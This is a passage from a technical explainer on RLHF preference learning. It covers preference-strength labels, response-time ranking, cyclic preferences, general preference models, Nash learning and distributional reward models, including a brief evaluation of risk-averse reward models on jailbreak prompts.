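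The five labelers who priced the 25,000 pairs told Whitfill and Slocum that this took roughly 6–10% longer than just choosing the better answer, which weakens the objection that recording strength takes too much effort. In one pair with a high price (6.34 on the dataset's scale), the worse answer to a question about data structures was just a spreadsheet error message. In a pair with a low price (0.13), both answers explained the term "nuclear family" correctly, but the better one was more formal and informative.

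The payments were hypothetical, but Whitfill and Slocum cite a meta-analysis to argue that stated and real payments usually don't differ greatly. Overstating every amount by the same factor would do no harm, but overstating the value of some kinds of improvement more than others would distort the trade-offs the data is meant to determine. Agreement between labelers was also only about 67% on a small shared set, and just one person priced each training pair.

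Comparing prices between people is even harder. Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation. This stops a rich labeler from counting for more than a poor one, but it also erases any real difference in how much the two care. Losing this difference matters little for a single developer's priorities, which are what their theory covers, but it matters a great deal for a case like the Pell Grant.

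Whitfill and Slocum's most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a labeler to say which model was better overall. Training on prices put more weight on the labeler's preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, where the price-based method was right in 44 and DPO in 16. (Both can be right if the labeler is indifferent.) This is good evidence that the prices a person gives predict their overall choice. The advantage may be inflated, because they piloted several designs and expanded one that looked promising.

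They also trained a 7-billion-parameter chatbot on the full dataset. On held-out pairs, the price-based version favoured the better answer 51.6% of the time and DPO 51.1%, both barely above chance. Weighting each pair by its price widened the gap, to 56.7% and 52.8%. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, the price-based version had a win rate of 5.9% and DPO 3.8%.

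DPO did better on pairs that differed mainly in style, at 66.7% against 55.6%. This tradeoff may be intended, since labelers who pay little for style are asking the model to prioritize other qualities. But the results were sensitive to the regularization strength. At one setting, the price-based version's unweighted accuracy rose to 65%, and at another, both methods fell to 34%.

Strength labels gave a much larger benefit in a simulation. When a reward model supplied exact strengths, training on them achieved a higher average reward after 2,000 steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. Whitfill and Slocum infer that strength labels would be worth collecting even if a developer could afford only a tenth as many. That inference depends on labels being far less noisy than the ones their labelers produced.

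### Comparing two preferences

Chittepu and colleagues avoid numbers altogether. Their labeler sees two comparisons, each with its preferred answer marked, and says which preference is stronger. The loss is

−ln σ(gap of the stronger preference − gap of the weaker preference)

Suppose a reward model gives the spelling pair a gap of 2 and the medical pair a gap of 1, and the labeler says the medical preference is stronger. The loss is 1.31. Training widens the medical gap but treats the spelling gap as a fixed number, because otherwise the model could lower the loss by reversing the spelling preference.

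The order of the improvements by size is the information missing from the two developers' datasets in Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility proof. With more prompts, that order may not be enough to show which combination of improvements is worth more. Improvements worth 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 have the same order as improvements worth 0.2, 0.2 and 100, but the first two together outweigh the third only in the first case. Enough comparisons with differences of intermediate size would distinguish the two cases. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a classic result that, under reasonable assumptions, a full ranking of differences determines utilities up to their zero point and unit.

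Chittepu and colleagues used language models instead of human raters in their experiments. They first derived the labels from numerical scores that language models gave each answer. Their method beat ordinary DPO in 62.4% of comparisons, about the same as the 61.3% for DPO with margins taken directly from the scores. They then had GPT-4.1 judge pairs of preferences drawn at random from a set of 5,000. Their method's win rate was 62.2%, compared with 56.9% for score-based margins.

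When the researchers chose comparisons so that every preference appeared equally often as the stronger one, accuracy at picking the better answer rose from 71% to 80%, but the win rate fell to 57.8%. Replacing the strength labels with coin flips did not reduce that accuracy, so the gain probably came from the choice of comparisons rather than from information about strength. The researchers did not test whether people can make these judgements reliably, and each one requires reading two prompts and four answers.

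### Response times and agreement

People tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger, and recording the time adds no work for them. Response time also depends on the annotator's speed and the length of the answers, so ResponseRank (Kaufmann et al.) compares times only within similar groups, such as one annotator's labels, and uses only the order of the times.

It ranks the comparisons in a group from fastest to slowest and adds a dummy item with a gap of 0 at the end. The model then assigns a probability to this ranking by picking items one at a time, each with probability proportional to e raised to the power of its gap. For two comparisons with gaps s₁ (faster) and s₂ (slower), the probability is

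e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1) × e^(s₂) / (e^(s₂) + 1)

If the faster choice has a gap of 2 and the slower one a gap of 1, the loss (minus the logarithm of this probability) is 0.72. If the gaps are swapped, the loss is 1.53. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training gives the same total loss in both cases. When a group has only one comparison, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry, so developers can mix in data with no record of strength.

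In simulations with artificial response times, ResponseRank matched Bradley–Terry's accuracy with 61–83% of the data. On MultiPref, a real dataset with 227 crowdworkers, response times did not help. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the workers' other tasks, such as writing justifications, obscured the relationship between response time and preference strength. Even without those tasks, response time would be an imperfect measure of preference strength, because raters can spot a typo quickly without caring much about it.

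They also used the method with two signals from MultiPref. Workers' own labels of "slight" or "clear" preference improved the score on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Agreement among the four workers who judged each pair improved it by 3.0 points and matched the Bradley–Terry result with about 30% fewer pairs. However, measuring agreement requires several labels per pair, and agreement is itself a win rate, so it cannot distinguish the spelling pair from the medical pair.

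## Cyclic preferences and disagreement: replacing the single score

However good the labels are, a standard reward model reduces them to one score per answer. One score cannot represent cyclic preferences. It also cannot show whether an answer with a middling score is acceptable to every rater or loved by some and worthless to others.

### What one score rules out

Suppose answer A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, a 70% win rate needs a reward gap of 0.85, so the three gaps would have to add up to about 2.5. But gaps around a loop always add up to zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once. If the dataset contains the three pairs equally often, each answer wins 70% of its comparisons with one of the other answers and 30% with the other, so all three have a Borda count of 0.5. Training therefore gives them the same score, and the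 model predicts a 50% win rate for every pair.

The result is worse if nobody compares C with A. The model then fits the other two pairs perfectly and predicts that A beats C 84% of the time, when the true figure is 30%.

A single score can give the wrong win rates even without a cycle. Suppose 70% of raters rank the answers A, B, C and 30% rank them C, B, A. Then A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 70% of the time. A model that fits the first two win rates must again predict that A beats C 84% of the time. If it is trained equally on all three pairs, it predicts 64% for A over B and for B over C, and 76% for A over C. The order is correct, but the first two win rates are too low and the third is too high.

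### Where cycles come from

One person can have cyclic preferences. The classic reference is the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1969 work on intransitivity, which *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites as a reason to move past single scores. A cycle can arise when someone ignores small differences on one criterion but not large ones. For example, a rater might pick the shorter of two answers unless it has at least two more errors than the longer one. Suppose answer A is the shortest and has two errors, B is longer and has one, and C is the longest and has none. The rater picks A over B and B over C for brevity, but C over A for accuracy.

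Majority voting can also produce a cycle even when each rater is consistent. If a third of raters rank three answers A > B > C, a third rank them B > C > A, and a third rank them C > A > B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, leaving ties aside, a reward model can represent a group's preferences if and only if the group's majority votes contain no cycle. Here "represent" means only that the answer a majority prefers gets the higher score. The predicted win rates can still be wrong. In this sense, a reward model can represent the raters who split 70–30 between opposite rankings.

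They also show that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. Their first model has at least three raters, each of whom ranks all n answers in a random order. The probability of a cycle is then at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. With three raters, for example, any three answers have a 1 in 18 chance of forming a majority cycle. Thirty answers can be split into ten separate trios, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least 1 − (17/18)¹⁰, or 44%. With 300 answers it is over 99%.

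The result also holds in the Luce model, where some answers are better than others. Each rater picks a favourite, choosing each answer with probability proportional to its weight, then picks again from the rest in the same way until all the answers are ranked. The weights must stay within fixed bounds as the list grows, so no answer can be overwhelmingly better than the others.

But neither model describes a population with cyclic preferences. In the Luce model, the share of the whole population that prefers one answer to another is exactly what Bradley–Terry predicts, and with random rankings every pair splits evenly. The cycles appear because a small, fixed panel votes on an ever longer list, and chance will give the wrong result in some close votes. The theorem is a good reason not to trust the majority votes of three or five raters on many similar answers, but it isn't evidence that people's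 underlying preferences are cyclic. A reward model fitted to enough raters from these populations would be right.

### Cycles or inconsistency?

Real data often cannot show whether preferences are cyclic. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) notes that some public datasets contain only two answers per prompt, too few to form a cycle.

Better evidence that raters are inconsistent comes from *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether RLHF labels reflect real preferences. It covers cases where one person scored nearly the same thing more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of 683 such pairs. One person gave the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how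 harmful prompts are, 16.7% of ratings of prompts with equivalent meanings differed by more than 30 points.

These people contradicted themselves, but they didn't rank three answers in a cycle. Even an observed cycle can be due to inconsistency, since a rater who flips a coin for each of three pairs will produce one a quarter of the time. To show a true cycle, researchers would need repeated labels on the same three pairs, with each answer beating the next in the cycle clearly more than 50% of the time. Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study from voting research that found cyclic preferences in real data, but how common they are in RLHF remains unclear.

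Cycles may also matter less if the reward model still gives the best answer the top score. Xiao and colleagues prove that it does when every pair of answers to a prompt gets exactly one label and one answer beats all the others. With one label per pair, an answer's Borda count is its number of wins, and an answer that wins every comparison has the most.

However, the answer must beat the others in the recorded labels, which may not match what most raters think. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two of five raters rank the answers A, B, C and three rank them C, A, B, so C beats each rival by three votes to two. If all five raters label every pair, A has a Borda count of 0.7 and C has 0.6, so the reward model scores A highest. If one randomly chosen rater labels each pair, C wins both its comparisons only 36% of the time, A wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time, and in the remaining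 24% the labels form a cycle and all three answers tie. Taking a majority vote on each pair first, as Xiao and colleagues suggest when there are several labels, would reliably select C, but it discards the size of each majority.

### Scoring pairs instead of answers

A general preference model gives a score to each pair of answers, so the scores around a loop need not add up to zero. Zhang and colleagues do this by having a language model turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates. With two coordinates, (a₁, b₁) for the first answer and (a₂, b₂) for the second, the pair's score is

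s = a₁b₂ − b₁a₂

and the logistic function turns s into the probability that the first answer wins. Swapping the answers reverses the sign of s, so the two probabilities always add up to 100%. If every answer has b = 1, the score is a₁ − a₂, which is Bradley–Terry. If three answers sit 120 degrees apart on a circle of radius 0.99, each beats the next with a score of 0.85, which reproduces the 70% cycle exactly. With enough coordinates, the model can represent any pattern of win rates strictly between 0 and 100%.

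Older pair models feed both answers to a language model together. They can represent cycles too, but comparing K answers takes on the order of K² runs, while embeddings need only one run per answer. These models' predictions can also change with the order in which the answers appear.

Zhang and colleagues tested their model on cycles they constructed from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates answers on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The model predicted 100% of the preferences correctly, compared with 50–63% for Bradley–Terry. Any single score must get at least one pair in a three-way cycle wrong, so Bradley–Terry could not have done much better than 67%. The result confirms, as expected, that the model can learn cycles when they exist.

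The evidence that the general preference model helps on ordinary data is mixed. On RewardBench, Zhang and colleagues report a gain over Bradley–Terry of 7.4 percentage points with a 2-billion-parameter model and 1.3 points with an 8-billion-parameter one. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on the newer RewardBench 2. The larger model scored 70.1% with Bradley–Terry and 70.1% or 69.7% with general preference models of two sizes.

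Chatbots trained with the general preference model also wrote longer answers. After three rounds of training, their raw win rates were higher than those of chatbots trained with Bradley–Terry in all four of Zhang and colleagues' main comparisons, but their length-corrected win rates were lower in all four. Longer answers probably explain at least some of the apparent gain.

Huang and colleagues also found that the embeddings cannot always represent an answer that beats every member of a cycle. With two coordinates they never can, because an answer beats only those less than half a turn ahead of it, and a cycle goes all the way round the circle. Extra coordinates help, but for any fixed number of them, some cycles still cannot have an overall winner. They therefore add an ordinary reward gap to the pair score, so that one part handles overall quality and the other handles cycles. This hybrid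 beat the best alternative on RewardBench 2 by 1.2 points with the smaller model and 0.9 with the larger.

### Nash learning

With pair scores there may be no highest-scoring answer to train towards. Nash learning from human feedback, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced, instead looks for a policy that no rival policy beats on average. A policy is the set of probabilities with which a language model gives each possible answer. The method solves

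max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

where P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that raters prefer an answer from policy π to one from its rival π′. In the 70% cycle, a policy that always answers A loses to C 70% of the time. A policy that gives each answer a third of the time wins exactly half its comparisons against anything, so it is the solution.

Liu and colleagues prove that, with no ties and no penalty for moving away from the original model, the solution mixes answers if and only if no single answer beats every other. They present this as a way to preserve minority preferences. This protection is fragile, because if 51% of raters prefer one answer to each alternative, the model will give only that answer.

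The stronger argument for Nash learning is its distortion. Gölz and colleagues show that it matches their lower bound for methods that see one comparison per user, which is roughly β/2 when β, the sensitivity of users' choices to utility, is large. RLHF does worse:

| Setting | Nash learning | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on change from the original model | About β/2 | At least about β, at most a multiple of β² |
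| Limited change, the two answers in each pair sampled independently | About β/2 | Grows at least exponentially with β |
| Limited change, the two answers sampled in a correlated way | About β/2 | No bound for a given β |

When the policy can move only a limited distance from the reference policy, Gölz and colleagues compare each method with the best policy within that limit. The sizes of RLHF's reward gaps then matter as well as their order, because they affect which improvements RLHF makes within the limit. These results are still worst cases, for a single prompt with unlimited data. But real RLHF does limit how far the policy moves, so its poor guarantees in this setting are a serious point against it.

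Nash learning still uses only how often an answer wins, so in the college-advice example it leaves out the Pell Grant, just as RLHF does. Even a general preference model that predicts win probabilities perfectly doesn't measure preference strength, so it can't distinguish the spelling pair from the medical pair if their win rates are the same.

### Learning a distribution of scores

Distributional preference learning gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single number. Siththaranjan and colleagues designed it to detect hidden context. The spread is meant to represent how an answer's value varies between raters or criteria, so it need not shrink with more data.

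In the mean-and-variance version, the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer and assumes that the scores follow a bell curve. The probability that A beats B is the probability that a random draw from A's curve exceeds one from B's:

P(A ≻ B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's mean is 1 higher and both standard deviations are 0.5, A wins 92% of the time. If both are 2, it wins 64%.

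The categorical version replaces the bell curve with a set of evenly spaced scores that developers choose, and the model predicts the probability that an answer has each one. To get A's chance of winning, it multiplies the two answers' probabilities for each pair of scores, then adds up the products where A's score is higher and half of those where the scores tie. In both versions, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice.

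Both versions draw the two scores independently, although the same rater judges both answers. If some raters value both answers more highly than other raters do, that shared difference cancels out in the comparison, so the model can't learn it.

To measure hidden context across a dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate

r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within answers)

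An r² of 1 means the answers themselves account for all the variation in value, and a lower r² suggests hidden context. In the first test, on synthetic data in which a hidden variable affected only some options, the method correctly gave those options a wide spread.

They then used HH-RLHF, a dataset in which raters judged half the pairs on helpfulness and the other half on harmlessness. With the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. The categorical version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. As expected, mixing the criteria lowered r² in both versions. But 0.53 was the result for the combined data in one version and for harmlessness alone in the other, so a developer would need a comparable dataset to interpret the number. A wide spread could also reflect either a conflict of values or the kind of erratic scoring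 that Ghafouri and colleagues found for "Hello", and the spread alone doesn't show which.

### Playing safe with the scores

A developer can use the spread to avoid answers that might be very bad. Siththaranjan and colleagues rank answers by the 0.01 quantile, the score that an answer has a 1% chance of falling below. For a bell curve, this is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations. Suppose a harmful but helpful answer has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, while a refusal has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The harmful answer's quantile is −2.7 and the refusal's is −0.2, so the refusal ranks higher despite its lower mean.

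They tested this in 2023 on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The table shows how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one, and how often it picked the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts.

| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
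| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The risk-averse categorical model preferred the harmful answer about half as often as the standard model trained on the same data, and lost 2 points of helpfulness accuracy. Both distributional models did worse than the standard one until the researchers applied the quantile, so learning a distribution was not enough on its own. The figures describe the reward models' choices between prepared answers, not the behaviour of a chatbot trained with those models. The hidden context was also known in this experiment. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who knows which criterion each rater used could train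 two separate models and combine them, and their method is meant for cases where nobody recorded the criterion.

### What the spread cannot tell

The evaluator in the earlier example always values A at 1 and values B at either 10 or 0, with A winning 60% of comparisons. A categorical model can fit this by giving A a fixed score and B a 40% chance of a higher one. This correctly shows that B divides opinion, but with only these two answers, the model could fit the data equally well by giving B the fixed score and A the spread. Even if the developer knows that A's value is fixed, they can't tell from the spread whether B's good cases are worth 10 or 2, because the labels are the same either way.

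The mean-and-variance version also assumes bell curves, which are symmetric, so it must give the higher mean to an answer that wins 60% of the time. It therefore puts A's average above B's, which is wrong if B's good cases are worth 10. Risk aversion doesn't fix this. B's worst case is 0 in both situations, so a cautious developer would choose A each time.

Comparisons with an answer worth 5 would distinguish the two cases, as they do for the Borda count. But the categorical model's predictions depend only on the order of its possible scores, not on the distances between them. If a developer relabeled the top score from 10 to 1,000, the averages and r² would change, but every predicted win rate would stay the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that when choices depend only on which answer has the higher value in the hidden context, no deterministic algorithm can always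 rank answers by their average utility, even with unlimited comparisons of every pair.
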